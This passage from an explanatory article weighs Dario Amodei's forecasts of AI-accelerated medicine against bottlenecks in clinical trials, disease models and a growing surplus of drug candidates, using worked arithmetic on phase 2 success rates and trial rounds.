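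Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, since insitro has spent eight years building its own collection of such data. By August 2026, none of insitro's own drugs had reached human testing.

Amodei's picture of AI as a working biologist is a reasonable answer for experiments on cells in a dish. These usually take days or weeks, and laboratories can run many at once, so AI could help fill even a 1,000-fold gap if somebody paid for the equipment. It is a weaker answer for diseases that develop slowly and mainly in humans. Deep Phenotype cites a study in which the two most widely used types of mouse model for Alzheimer's disease reproduced only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients. DeepTech reports Koller's point that adding processors cannot compress years of Alzheimer's disease into a few days.

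### Too many candidates

If AI gets better at designing molecules than at understanding diseases, companies may soon have more drug candidates than they can test. Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI for drug discovery, warned in October 2026 that this "drug abundance" would be hard to absorb in the near term. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares the problem to a Ferrari and an old Toyota waiting at the same slow toll booth.

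Many companies are already working on the same familiar targets. *Uneven Frontiers*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that in 2025 more than 100 programmes were aimed at PD-1, a cancer target, and as many at the hormone system that semaglutide acts on. Deep Phenotype reports that the number of new targets entering development fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, even though the total number of programmes had nearly doubled since 2015.

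Extra candidates can still help if companies can tell which are better. Suppose the industry can run 400 phase 2 trials a year and 28% of candidates would pass, giving 112 successes. If AI doubles the supply to 800 candidates of the same average quality and companies choose 400 at random, they still get 112 successes. If they use a forecast that is right 74% of the time to choose the 400, they get about 176.

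That calculation is probably too generous, since nobody has shown that forecasts are that accurate for new kinds of drug. But it shows that Booth's worry and Amodei's optimism are compatible. An abundance of drug candidates would waste a lot of money if companies tested nearly identical drugs, but it would help patients if AI could also identify the better candidates.

### When one trial leads to another

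Finding a treatment for a poorly understood disease often takes several rounds of trials. Researchers test one idea, learn from the failure and test another. Suppose each round takes one year of laboratory work and four years of human testing, and researchers need five rounds to succeed.

| Situation | Time per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 5 | 25 years |
| Laboratory work ten times faster | 4.1 years | 5 | 20.5 years |
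| Faster laboratory work and better ideas | 4.1 years | 2 | 8.2 years |
| Faster laboratory work, better ideas and one-year trials | 1.1 years | 2 | 2.2 years |

In this example, better ideas save far more time than faster laboratory work. A company could also test several ideas in the same round. If ten drugs each have a 28% chance of passing phase 2 and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one passes is:

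1 − 0.72¹⁰ ≈ 96%

But if all ten act on the same wrong target, they will probably all fail, and the researchers will need another round.

Amodei assumes that trials take about a year and that each problem needs only "a few tries." His forecast covers five to ten years, which is enough time for five to ten one-year rounds of trials but only one or two four-year rounds. His forecast is therefore more plausible for infections and fast-growing cancers, where a strong effect shows quickly, than for dementia or heart disease.

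Amodei thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more in that time. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a director of Anthropic, disagrees. He says AI will not cure cancer within a decade (קאהאן, 2026, *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*), and that we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. Nobody can measure that percentage, but Novartis pays for many trials and has good reason to know how often the results surprise people. According to Transformer, Amodei wrote in August 2026 that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

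Amodei's most ambitious medical forecast is that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Kimmel told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Amodei agrees that this is a problem, and suggests that researchers may most need reliable biomarkers of ageing, ones that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing itself. He adds in a footnote that even if AI succeeded within five to ten years, we might not know it by then.
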